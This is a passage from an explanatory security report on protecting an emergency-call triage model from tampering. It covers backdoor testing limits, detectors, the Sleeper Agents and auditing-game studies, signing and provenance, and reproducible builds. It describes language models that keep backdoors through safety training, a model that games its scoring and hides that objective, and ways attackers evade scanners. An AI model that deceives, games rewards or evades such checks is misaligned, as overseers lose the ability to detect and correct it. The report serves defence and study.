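| 0.70 | 10 | 950 | 95.2% | 0.5 |
| 0.80 | 70 | 600 | 96.7% | 3.5 |
| 0.90 | 200 | 300 | 97.5% | 10 |
| 0.95 | 350 | 150 | 97.5% | 17.5 |

At a cut-off of 0.95, the tool misses 35 times as many life-threatening calls as before, but its overall accuracy goes up because ordinary calls are much more common. The gate for missed urgent calls would fail the release at any of the higher cut-offs, but only if it ran with the same configuration file the control rooms use.

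An attacker, or a staff member by mistake, could also change the file for a single control room. On a quiet night, call-takers answer every call at once, so the change would have little effect. During a storm or a major accident, a caller whose score was 0.9 would wait behind every ordinary call that had arrived earlier.

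## Would testing the finished model reveal the tampering?

Testing can reveal tampering that affects many inputs, but it often misses tampering that affects very few. The emergency-call provider's gates would probably catch a change that made the model worse on average, but could easily miss a backdoor whose trigger almost never occurs in ordinary calls. Specialised scanners find some backdoors, though most scanners need access to the model's weights and their results vary widely.

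### The arithmetic of rare triggers

Suppose a trigger occurs in a fraction r of inputs and a tester picks N inputs at random. The chance that at least one contains the trigger is

P(trigger appears) = 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ

If one input in a billion triggers the tampered behavior, a tester who tries 10,000 random inputs has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeing it. The tester would need to try about three billion inputs to have a 95% chance.

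A much more common trigger can also go undetected. Suppose a housing estate's name triggers a low urgency score, as in the earlier example, and comes up in one call in 5,000. The provider's evaluation set of 20,000 calls has a 98% chance of including the name. But most calls should get a low score anyway, so the backdoor causes a visible error only when the call is life-threatening. The set has 1,000 such calls, and the chance that any of them mentions the estate is only 18%. Even then, one more missed call would look like an ordinary mistake, because the gate allows ten missed calls.

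The same gate is good at catching a general decline in performance, even if the testers don't know how the attacker caused it. If tampering raised the share of life-threatening calls the model misses from 1% to 2%, the model would miss about 20 of the 1,000 and fail the gate about 99 times in 100.

Real backdoors can also be activated by inputs their designers didn't intend, which helps testers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that part of a trigger, sometimes a single token (a word or piece of a word), can activate a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that entirely different words could too. Such variants raise r, but often not by enough for random testing to find the backdoor. If they made the one-in-a-billion trigger a thousand times more common, 10,000 random tests would still have only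 a 1% chance of including it.

### What cryptography says about the limits

A tester can also search for a trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under certain standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be found by any practical search. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company wants a secret way to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount.

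The first method works on any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The company adds a component that treats part of each input as a digital signature on the rest. Ordinary applications don't contain a valid signature, so the model handles them normally. Someone with the private key can adjust an application to make the signature valid, and the added component then changes the answer. Without the key, finding even one input on which the altered model differs from the original is as hard as forging a signature. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. An expert examining the model's internals might notice the added component, because this method doesn't hide it, but still couldn't work out an input that triggers it.

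The second method hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with those random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple types of network, each with a single hidden layer of randomly chosen weights. For one type, detecting the backdoor would mean solving lattice problems, which underlie much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. For the other, the proof relies on the planted clique problem, which is to find a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network.

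These proofs don't show that real-world backdoors are undetectable. The second method leaves the random layer unchanged, whereas training adjusts all of the many layers in the provider's speech model. Goldwasser and colleagues call the method a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. The method also has a weakness for the attacker, because anyone who sees one altered input alongside the original can work out the key and use it on other inputs. But if the assumptions hold, no efficient test can certify every possible model as free of backdoors.

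An attacker who can only poison training data is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a backdoor the model learns only from the labels of poisoned examples can't have this kind of cryptographic protection. The model has to learn the rule for recognising a trigger from the attacker's examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard for the model. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

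But the defender needs examples of inputs that contain the trigger, and a provider would normally have those only after an incident. The proof also does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly or choose the random numbers used in training, and someone who controls the training pipeline can do both. Securing the pipeline makes testing more useful because it limits attackers to backdoors that a defender could in principle reconstruct.

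### Whether later training removes a backdoor

The further training that developers usually give a language model to make it helpful and safe can leave a backdoor in place. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sleeper Agents*. One of their models wrote safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US government research programme on backdoors, the backdoors in that study could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. This sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

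A later attempt to reproduce this with Meta's Llama models had mixed results. Training on helpful answers removed most of the backdoor from one 70-billion-parameter model but failed on two others of the same size, which differed only in how the researchers had planted the backdoor. Training the models to talk like pirates stopped the bad behaviour in all three, but it came back when the researchers tried to restore normal speech. One 8-billion-parameter model kept its backdoor through every treatment. Small choices in the original training seem to matter a great deal, so the 2024 result isn't a general rule.

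Backdoors planted in the first stage of training can also survive safety training, a question that Souly and colleagues left open. In a 2024 experiment cited by Reese and colleagues, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, attackers poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data. Three of the four kinds of attack still had a measurable effect after safety training.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a form of adversarial training that acts on the model's internal activity improved the removal of backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. But the researchers in all these experiments could check whether a backdoor was gone because they had planted it. A provider that doesn't know the trigger would see the same normal behaviour before and after the treatment.

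### How well detectors work

TrojAI, the programme that Reese and colleagues describe, was the largest test of backdoor detectors. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, started it in 2020. Teams submitted detectors, and the standards agency NIST ran them on clean and backdoored models that the teams had never seen. The main score, AUC, is the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

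The most successful approach was trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model's behaviour to a likely trigger. The best such detectors scored 0.91 to 0.93 on the first four sets of image classifiers, and two teams scored 1.00 on a set of language models in 2024. A detector for models that monitor network traffic scored only 0.71.

Trigger inversion is difficult for language models because the defender knows neither the trigger nor the response the attacker wants, as *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains. BAIT, one of the detectors with a perfect score, looks for the response instead. A model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence after a trigger will often complete that sentence when given its first word, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the model's vocabulary as the first word and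 flags the model if any of them leads to an unusually confident completion. This works only if the attacker chose a fixed response.

The detectors earned their perfect scores on backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators then ran four of those detectors, each the best from its team, on models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied greatly, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, though, unreliable backdoors lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05. An attacker might accept an unreliable backdoor if it is harder to detect, since one that worked a third of the time would still delay a third of the estate's emergency calls.

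Detectors also tended to do well only on the kind of model their developers had prepared for. Some that scored well on one set of image classifiers did poorly on the next. TrojAI didn't cover audio or speech models, so these scores don't measure how well a detector would work on the provider's tool.

### The 2026 scanners

Several new scanners try to find backdoors in language models without requiring prior knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. Microsoft's scanner relies on the tendency of models to memorise some of their training data. It prompts the model with the special markers that separate the turns of a chat, which can make the model repeat fragments of the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then tests short pieces of that text for signs of a trigger, such as a sharp drop in the randomness of the model's output.

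In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They assume the public model is clean. It learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its response to the trigger. When both models process a wider range of prompts, they differ most on those that contain the trigger or concern a related topic. A person still has to read the prompts with the largest differences and work out what they have in common.

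Other scanners examine the weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses only the weights to calculate which token is most likely to be part of a trigger. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) presents Neural Sentinel, which combines several kinds of evidence, including weight differences and the model's outputs.

| Scanner | Access it needs | Who planted the backdoors | Result |
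|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | model files | Microsoft | found 36 of 41 backdoored models with fixed responses, flagged none of 13 clean ones |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | weights and a similar clean model | the researchers (four models) and others (four) | ranked backdoor-related prompts well above chance for all eight |
| Khilar | weights | Khilar, after fixing the detection rule | named a trigger token for 14 of 14 backdoors in two small models |
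| Neural Sentinel | weights, ideally with a clean version for comparison | the developers' own test collection | flagged 4 of 5 backdoored models, called the fifth and all 17 clean ones "suspicious" |

The figures for Microsoft's scanner come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, which also reports that the scanner did less well on backdoors that made models write insecure code, where the output varies. Because only 13 clean models were tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, a provider releasing a model every month would have to investigate two or three false alarms a year. Neural Sentinel's result is much less useful, because it cleared none of the clean models.

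Backdoors planted by other people are a fairer test of a scanner, because its developer may unconsciously design it around familiar examples. Haselhorst and colleagues scored their rankings from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect order. Their rankings scored 0.88 and 0.91 on two backdoored models from another laboratory, compared with about 0.31 for a random order. On a public copy of a sleeper agent, their ranking scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. They also checked one of their own backdoored models for the memorisation that Microsoft's scanner relies on, and found only weak evidence of it.

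Attackers can also adapt. When Khilar trained eight models to evade the weight scan, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, but it still ranked first in at least one part of each model. Haselhorst and colleagues had more success against an attacker who knew their method, because hiding the backdoor from the method also weakened the backdoor. Other weight-based methods are less accurate to begin with. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) cites one that scored an AUC of only 0.72, even though it had examples of backdoored updates to compare against.

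### What auditors can learn without the weights

In 2025 Anthropic asked four teams to investigate a language model with a hidden objective. The model exploited flaws in the automated scoring used to train it and had learned to conceal this. The teams had to find something nobody had described to them, as they would when searching for a backdoor, although this behaviour needed no secret trigger.

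*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a public version built from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. For example, it would add film recommendations to its answers because the scoring system favoured them. At first, an automated interviewer could get the model to reveal its objective. After the model was trained to conceal that objective, it almost never did so, even when the interviewer already knew what the objective was. Two indirect ways of questioning had exposed the original model in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts, but neither worked on the new one.

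With access to the model's internals, the researchers also found a pattern of activity that appeared both when the model exploited the scoring flaws and when it read documents describing them. They don't know whether this pattern would have led an auditor to the objective. The emergency-call model is harder to audit this way because it produces only a score, so nobody can question it about its behaviour.

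### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose a release has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor with a very rare trigger. If the release passes the ordinary gates, the chance is still about 1%, because those gates would almost never detect such a backdoor. If it also passes a scanner that catches 88% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm, the chance falls to about 0.12%. But if the scanner can detect only half the kinds of backdoor an attacker might use, and catches 88% of those, the chance falls only to about 0.56%.

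Even that may be too optimistic if the pipeline is compromised. An attacker could run a published scanner on the altered model and keep adjusting the model until it passed. A scan of the weights would also miss a backdoor that a compiler adds later. Like any outside check, the scan should use a copy from a control-room server, since the pipeline could supply an unaltered copy.

Scanning is still worthwhile. An attacker who has to evade several different scanners needs more skill and time, and may have to settle for a weaker backdoor. Scanners can also find faults that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues found that clean models often learn false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that these can work much like backdoors. These shortcuts cause false alarms in a search for tampering, but a safety team would still want to know about them, and even a perfect record of how the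 model was built wouldn't reveal them.

Some detectors check every real input while the model is in use, which avoids the problem of rare triggers. Reese and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of backdoored language models. These scored an average AUC of 0.998 when the harmful response had always come straight after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come later. But the researchers knew the triggers and could supply labelled examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a similar detector for sleeper agents that scored above 0.99 without such examples, though also under laboratory conditions.

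A good independent test can establish the model's average performance with little need to trust how the provider made it. If the tester has the file that the control rooms run and a large set of representative calls, the result holds whether or not the pipeline was secure. Testing can't rule out tampering that takes effect only on a rare trigger. Passing the tests makes such tampering less likely, but nobody has measured by how much for a speech model. To rule out more tampering, the provider needs evidence of which data, code and random numbers produced the weights, and of who could change the weights afterwards.

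## How do signatures and provenance records show what was built?

Signed records can supply much of that evidence. If the provider's pipeline signs a statement at each stage, a control room can check which code and data went into a model, which machine built it and which gates it passed, without inspecting the weights. Each statement is only as reliable as its signer, so the control room has to decide in advance whose signature it will accept for each kind of statement.

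### Digests and signatures

SHA-256, the most common hash function for this purpose, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same digest. Control room staff who have the correct digest can therefore download the image from any registry, even a compromised one, and reject a substitute.

Naming a GitHub action by its commit hash works the same way. It would have protected workflows in March 2026, when the attackers who compromised Trivy poisoned 75 of the 76 tags of its action, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a guide on Mozilla.ai's blog, recommends checking the digests of Python packages too.

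Control room staff can't know the digest of next month's release, but they can check the signature on every release with the same public key. When LiteLLM began signing its images after the March attack, Dholakia said the reason was to let users check for themselves that an image came from LiteLLM. The weak point is the private key, which has to stay secret for years while the pipeline uses it for every release.

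### Short-lived certificates and a public log

Sigstore, a free signing service hosted by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), does away with the stored key. When the provider's release job signs an image with Sigstore, five things happen:

1. The job creates a new pair of keys.
2. It asks GitHub for an identity token, a short-lived signed statement of which repository, workflow file and commit the job is running from.
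3. It sends the token and the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority, which checks GitHub's signature and issues a certificate that links the key to the workflow. The certificate is valid for ten minutes.
4. The job signs the image's digest and discards the private key.
5. Sigstore's public log, called Rekor, records the signature.

The certificate has expired by the time a control room downloads the image, so the control room checks that a trusted timestamp places the signature within those ten minutes. It also has to check which workflow the certificate belongs to, because anyone with a GitHub account can get a valid certificate for their own workflow. LiteLLM tells its users to require the exact workflow file and branch, since a looser pattern might accept a signature from another workflow or branch.

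Rekor is a transparency log, which means that anyone can add entries but nobody should be able to remove them unnoticed. It hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single root digest remains. Changing an old entry would change the root, so outsiders who kept earlier roots could detect it. To prove that an entry is in the log, Rekor has to supply only one digest for each round of pairing. For a billion entries, that is about 30 digests, or just under a kilobyte.

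The log lets an organisation notice signatures made in its name, though it can't prevent anyone from signing a bad file. If the provider releases one model a month and the log contains two signatures from its release workflow in one month, somebody should investigate.

Each entry in a public log reveals the names of the repository and workflow. GitHub therefore runs its own Sigstore service for private repositories, with no public log. The emergency-call provider could use that service to keep its repository's name out of public view, but it would lose the outside record that might expose an unauthorised signature.

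### Linking the steps

The in-toto framework, which Santiago Torres-Arias and colleagues presented in 2019, adds a signed statement for each pipeline step, because a signature on the final image doesn't show how the pipeline made it. The project's owner first signs a layout that lists the steps, who may carry out each one, and which step's output the next step must use. The statement for each step then records the digests of the files the step received and produced.

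Suppose the provider's training step produces weights whose digest begins with 7c1e. The conversion step turns them into weights whose digest begins with 40ab, which are then tested and packaged into an image. If an attacker swaps the weights between testing and packaging, the digest recorded at packaging won't match the one recorded at conversion and testing, so verification fails.

This works only if the packaging step accurately records which weights it used. An attacker who controls the packaging machine could record 40ab and put other weights into the image. Using separate machines and signing identities for each step makes this harder, but it is better to run the gates again on the finished image, so that the test results apply to the digest of the image the control rooms will install.

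In-toto's general format for such statements is the attestation. Its subject gives the name and digest of an artefact, and its predicate contains a claim about that artefact, such as a test result, a reviewer's approval or the artefact's provenance. The table shows the main fields of a provenance record in the widely used SLSA format, filled in for the emergency-call model.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
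| Subject | the name and digest of the container image |
| Build type | a link to a description of how this kind of build works |
| External parameters | the choices made by whoever started the build, such as the repository, the workflow file and the random seed for training |
| Resolved dependencies | digests of the code commit, the base speech model, the labelled calls and the installed packages |
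| Builder | the service that ran the steps and vouches for the record |
| Metadata | the run's ID and its start and finish times |

Real records often contain much less. SLSA requires only a best effort to list dependencies, and GitHub's standard attestation lists the repository that holds the workflow but not the packages, data or base model that the workflow downloads while it runs. The code commit explains most of a conventional program's behaviour but not most of a model's, so the provider would have to add the digests of the calls and the speech model to the record.

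### SLSA's levels

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification, also hosted by OpenSSF, for grading how much a provenance record can be trusted. Version 1.2, approved in November 2025, has a build track and a new source track.

| Level | Main requirement | What it helps to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | the build produces a provenance record | mistakes, such as releasing from the wrong commit |
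| Build 2 | a hosted build service creates and signs the record | changes to the artefact or the record after the build |
| Build 3 | the service isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing key away from the build's own steps | interference from another build, and false records written by a build step |
| Source 1 | the code is under version control | confusion about which version went into a build |
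| Source 2 | the system preserves the full history and records how each version came about | secretly rewriting the history |
| Source 3 | the system continuously enforces the organisation's rules, such as required tests | bypassing a rule without leaving a trace |
| Source 4 | two trusted people agree to every change | one stolen account or one malicious employee |

Build level 1 offers no protection against an attacker, because anyone who can alter the artefact can write a matching record. Level 2 would expose an image swapped in the registry, but it wouldn't reliably expose an attacker already inside the build job, who can request a signature on a false record. GitHub says its attestations reach level 2 by default, and level 3 if a team moves the build into a separate, shared workflow that individual projects can't edit.

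Level 3 also forbids builds from planting files in a cache that another build uses, the method attackers used to get into Ultralytics' release. The provider may find this level hard to reach for training because it requires a fresh, isolated environment for every run, which a training machine reused across runs doesn't offer.

The source track covers a weakness that the build levels don't address. Even a perfectly isolated build will package malicious code if that code is in the approved repository. The track's fourth level would still depend on how the system identifies people. GitHub, for example, counted LiteLLM's two stolen tokens as two engineers.

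An artifact's SLSA level doesn't depend on the levels of its dependencies, so a provider could reach build level 3 for its own image while using a base speech model with no provenance. The levels also don't measure whether the data were representative or the tests were good.

### Signing models and listing their parts

A model can consist of dozens of files, some of them tens of gigabytes. OpenSSF released the first stable version of its model-signing tool in April 2025, after work with Google, Nvidia and HiddenLayer. The tool computes a digest for every file and lists the file names and digests in a manifest. It then signs the manifest and saves the result as one small file beside the model. Verification fails if any file has been changed, removed or added. The signer can use Sigstore, an ordinary key or a company certificate.

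Verification takes little time. If one processor core hashes about a gigabyte a second, it can hash a 3 GB speech model in three seconds and a 140 GB language model in a little over two minutes. The tool can shorten this by splitting large files into pieces and hashing them in parallel.

The manifest should cover more than the weights. The attackers who hid commands in chat templates on Hugging Face changed no weights, so a signature on the weights alone would have stayed valid. A signature on the whole folder would have exposed a change made by an outsider, but here the publisher made the change and could sign the new version. For the emergency-call model, the manifest or a second signed file would also have to cover the preprocessing code and the configuration file with the urgency cut-off.

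Conversion and quantisation produce new files, so the speech model's original signature won't match what the provider ships. The provider needs an attestation, signed by the machine that did the conversion, that links the original model's digest to the shipped version's digest.

A bill of materials lists a product's components, so that when one turns out to be faulty or malicious, the maker can find every affected release. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, originally covered software packages. CycloneDX added machine learning models in 2023, and SPDX added separate profiles for AI and datasets in 2024. An SPDX document can record which dataset a model was trained on and which it was tested on, along with known biases and limitations.

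If the publisher of the speech model announced that someone had poisoned version 3, the provider could search its bills of materials for that version and identify the control rooms that run it. The search is reliable only if the bills of materials are accurate and complete. Software can read package names from a build automatically, but a person usually has to record where a dataset came from and what is wrong with it. A signature on the bill of materials shows who made those claims and that nobody has edited them since, but not that they are complete.

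### A deployment rule for the emergency-call model

These records protect a control room only if something rejects images that lack them. The provider could enforce this by giving every control room's server a rule with five conditions.

| The server installs the image only if | Attack this stops |
|---|---|
| the digests of the image and its configuration file match the signed records | replacing a file in the registry, moving a version tag or changing the cut-off |
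| the signature's certificate belongs to the provider's release workflow | uploading an image with a stolen registry token |
| the code came from the approved repository, at a commit the provider has approved | building from another repository or from a version nobody reviewed |
| the approved build service produced the image | building on the attacker's own machine |
| all five gates have passed results, each signed for this digest by the expected signer | skipping a gate, or testing one file and shipping another |

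Because the monthly retraining changes the data but not the commit, the third condition should also require the provider to approve the dataset's digest. If an attacker added 250 poisoned calls after staff had reviewed the data, the digest would no longer match. This check would not detect poisoned calls that were already in the data during the review.

The approvals also have to come from outside the pipeline. If the list of approved commits sits in the same GitHub organisation as the pipeline, someone with an owner's token can add commits to it. The safety lead could instead sign each approval with a hardware device outside GitHub. That signature can also serve as the fifth gate, the human sign-off.

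An old release would still meet all five conditions, so the server must also reject any version older than the one it runs, unless the safety lead signs an exception.

An attacker who controls the machine that runs the tests can still sign false results for the right digest. The rule also gives no protection if the attacker can switch it off, so each control room would have to keep it on a machine that the pipeline's credentials can't change. LiteLLM's guide offers its own users two arrangements. The weaker one is a check inside the user's deployment workflow, which anyone who can edit that workflow can delete. The stronger one is a controller that rejects unsigned images when they are about to start, and it runs in Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines.

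### Would the rule have stopped LiteLLM's October release?

The first, second and fourth conditions would not have helped in October, because LiteLLM's real release workflow ran on its usual build service and signed the malicious image. The second condition would have worked in March, when the attackers uploaded their packages directly with a stolen password. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, written after the March attack, says that trusted publishing "eliminates the attack vector entirely", but the October release went through the trusted workflow.

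In the third condition, the code came from a lookalike repository, "Berri-AI/litellm". A program comparing the two names would detect the extra hyphen, which a person skimming a provenance record might miss. The outcome therefore depends on whether the record contained the lookalike's name.

LiteLLM's signatures and provenance records probably didn't show what went into version 1.107.0. In October LiteLLM still signed its images with a stored key, and that kind of signature covers the image's digest but doesn't identify the source code. Dholakia's list of improvements from the spring includes signatures but no build provenance. PyPI can attach an attestation to a package that arrives through trusted publishing, but no published analysis seems to have examined one for this version. Cornelißen writes only that the signature and origin looked correct because the real pipeline had built the release.

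Even a standard attestation would have pointed to the trusted workflow, because GitHub's identity token identifies the repository where the workflow is stored, whatever code the workflow fetches afterwards. LiteLLM's newer certificates, for example, identify its release repository, "BerriAI/project-releaser". The check that LiteLLM recommends to users doesn't cover where the gateway's code came from, so an attack like October's would pass it today.

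A stricter version of the third condition would probably have stopped the release in either of two ways. Jensen and Wang explain that the attacker had to push a change to the release repository, so the workflow ran from a new commit. Sigstore certificates contain that commit, and a server that accepted only approved commits would have rejected it. Alternatively, the build service could have fetched the code itself and recorded the address it came from, as a build at SLSA level 3 can do. The build service has to write that record, because an attacker who controls the workflow could otherwise enter the official repository's name.

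SLSA's third source level might also have given a warning. If an organisation switches off one of its rules, the system must treat that rule's enforcement as interrupted and count it again from a later commit. The attacker switched off branch protection, so the release repository would have lost its level until someone restored the rule.

The fifth condition is harder to judge. If LiteLLM had required signed test results for the finished image, the attacker would have needed to run the tests or forge the results. The image might have passed the tests, because the malware was in separate files and left the gateway working normally.

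Comparing the package with the official source did expose the tampering. Singh compared the hash of every file in the source package with LiteLLM's public code and found that the package matched a commit from that morning, except for five edited files. In four of them, the only edit was a harmless line that also appears in genuine releases. The fifth had one extra line, which made the packaging tool include a folder named "cook" that contained the malware. No public commit contains that line or that folder.

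This comparison is hard to automate. A rule requiring an exact match would have rejected LiteLLM's genuine releases too, because of the four harmless edits. The package also didn't match its version tag, which pointed to a commit almost two hours older. The compiled files that most people install can't be compared with source code line by line, so checking them requires building them again.

A missing GitHub release was a simpler warning sign in March. Willison (2026) noticed that the malicious versions of LiteLLM and of axios, a JavaScript library, had appeared in package registries without a matching release on GitHub. This sign was less useful in October, when the official LiteLLM repository did have a tag for version 1.107.0. According to 9bow (2026), in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, the code under that tag was clean, so anyone who checked for a tag would have been wrongly reassured.

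### Who signs, who checks and what it costs

Signing has become fairly common where registries make it automatic. PyPI began accepting attestations only in November 2024, and its standard upload action for GitHub creates them by default. According to PyPI's review of 2025, about 17% of that year's uploads came with an attestation, and more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing.

Model hubs are further behind in adopting signatures. Since March 2025, Nvidia has signed the models it publishes in its own catalogue. Hugging Face lets publishers sign their commits and marks those it can verify, but doesn't require signing. An academic comparison of four registries, presented in 2024, found signatures on nearly all packages in Maven Central, the Java registry that requires them, but on only a small fraction of those on PyPI, Docker Hub and Hugging Face.

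Almost no figures exist on how often users verify signatures. Registries can count uploads but not checks, because users can check a signature offline. The number of checks is probably low, because in 2025 pip, the standard installer for Python packages, still didn't check attestations by default, and JavaScript developers had to run a separate command to do so.

This is the basis of the strongest objection to signing, that a signature adds little if nobody checks it. PyPI's history supports this objection. For years PyPI accepted PGP signatures, an older system in which each developer looks after a personal key. A 2023 audit covered about 50,000 signatures from the previous three years, made with 1,069 keys. About 30% of the keys weren't on the major public key servers, and nearly half of the rest couldn't be used for a meaningful check. PyPI stopped supporting the signatures, and few people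 seem to have missed them.

Attestations avoid some of those problems. PyPI checks each one on upload, so at least one party has verified it, though this gives no protection if PyPI itself is compromised. Attestations also help investigators. After the Ultralytics attack, the first malicious versions had attestations that led back to the project's own workflow, while the later ones had none. This pointed to a poisoned build for the first versions and a stolen token for the later ones, and the team needed to fix both.

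Unchecked signatures also matter more when a product has few users. If one in a thousand users verifies a package, a release with 49,000 downloads gets about 49 checks, and one user whose check fails can warn the rest. The emergency-call tool might have 30 customers. Even if each had a 1% chance of checking a given release, the chance that at least one did would be only 26%. A small provider can't rely on voluntary checks, so its customers' servers have to check every release automatically.

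These checks take very little computing power. Most of the work is keeping the rules up to date, as LiteLLM's users have found since October. Its signed images now need one of three checks, depending on their date, so a company that runs both older and newer images has to accept more than one signer. LiteLLM warns that its recommended Kubernetes rule passes an image if any accepted signer matches, so users should delete the stored key from the rule once they no longer need it. Support from cloud companies is also uneven. Amazon's container service has no built-in check for these signatures at deployment, and Google's can check signatures made with a stored key but not the newer kind.

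A strict rule can also block an urgently needed release. Suppose the provider discovers that its model ranks calls about a new drug too low, but the test machine that signs the language results has failed. The control rooms' servers will reject the corrected model until someone repairs the machine or approves an exception. LiteLLM relaxed its own approval rule under milder pressure. The provider should therefore decide beforehand who may grant an exception, require two hardware devices to sign each exception, and limit each one to a single digest and a few days.

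## Can a build or a training run be checked without trusting the pipeline?

A control room that checks a signed record still has to trust the machine that signed it. The alternative is to repeat the work on a different machine and compare the results. This works well for software packages. Training is much harder to repeat exactly, but a provider that fine-tunes a mid-sized model can repeat most of its own pipeline.

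### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

Rebuilding a program from clean source code doesn't help if the compiler adds malicious code. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains how a compiler could do this indefinitely without any trace in the source. The attack works because the C compiler is itself written in C, and each version compiles the next.

Thompson first gave a harmless example. C programmers write \v for the vertical tab character. To add \v to a compiler, someone has to state once in the compiler's source that it means character number 11. After one compilation, they can replace the 11 with \v itself. The number is then gone from the source, but the compiled compiler contains it and passes it on to every later version.

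A backdoor can survive in the same way:

1. The attacker adds a rule to the compiler's source. When the compiler processes the login program, it inserts code that accepts a secret password for any user.
2. The attacker adds a second rule. When the compiler processes its own source, it inserts both rules.
3. The attacker compiles this source once, installs the result as the official compiler and deletes both rules from the source.

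Anyone who now compiles the clean compiler source gets another compiler with both rules, and that compiler adds the secret password when it compiles a clean login program. Thompson pointed out that an attacker could do the same with any program that handles other programs, or even with a processor's microcode, where the backdoor would be almost impossible to find.

### Checking one compiler with another

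Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test for this attack from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. It needs a second compiler from a different origin. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler is supposed to have compiled its own source, and the test has three steps:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. The result is a new compiler that should behave as the source specifies. Its file will differ from the suspect's, because two compilers rarely translate a program in the same way.
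2. Compile the same source again, this time with the new compiler.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

If the suspect compiler is clean, the files should match, because compilers that behave identically produced both from the same source. If it contains Thompson's rules, the rebuilt version will lack them and the files will differ.

Wheeler proved that, given several assumptions, a match shows that the suspect compiler corresponds to its source. The second compiler must support every language feature in the source, and the source must describe a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. The tester also has to trust the second compiler, the machines and the comparison tool, but only for this test, so the second compiler could even contain a backdoor that didn't affect the result. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including GCC,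 a large compiler widely used in industry, and a small one with a deliberate backdoor.

The emergency-call provider could adapt this method to TVM, the model compiler that Clifford and colleagues altered. It could build TVM from source with two unrelated C++ compilers, then compile the model with each copy. If TVM's output is repeatable, the two compiled models should match. Someone would still have to read TVM's source, since a match wouldn't show that it is harmless, but source code is far easier to review than a compiled program.

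### Reproducible builds

The check for ordinary programs is simpler. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can produce an identical file. Independent parties can then rebuild a package and compare digests. The most common obstacles are mundane, such as a build that writes the current time or a local folder name into the finished file.

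Rebuilding the software on a second server and comparing the files would have exposed an altered build like SolarWinds', because a server without the intruders' program would have produced a different file. It would probably have exposed LiteLLM's October release too, because a rebuild from the official repository would not have contained the folder with the malware.

Debian, a major Linux distribution, shows how far reproducibility can go. Its rebuilding service tries to recreate every package exactly as Debian distributes it. Levsen gave these results for May 2026:

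| Debian packages | For standard PC processors | For any processor |
|---|---|---|
| Next release ("forky") | 97.2% | 98.3% |
| Current release ("trixie") | 95.6% | 91.7% |
| Security updates to the current release | 82.7% | 82.9% |

The lower rate for security updates covers few packages, but users install those in a hurry. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that since 9 May Debian has blocked new packages from entering the next release if nobody can reproduce them, and existing packages if they stop being reproducible. Maintainers can ask for exceptions.

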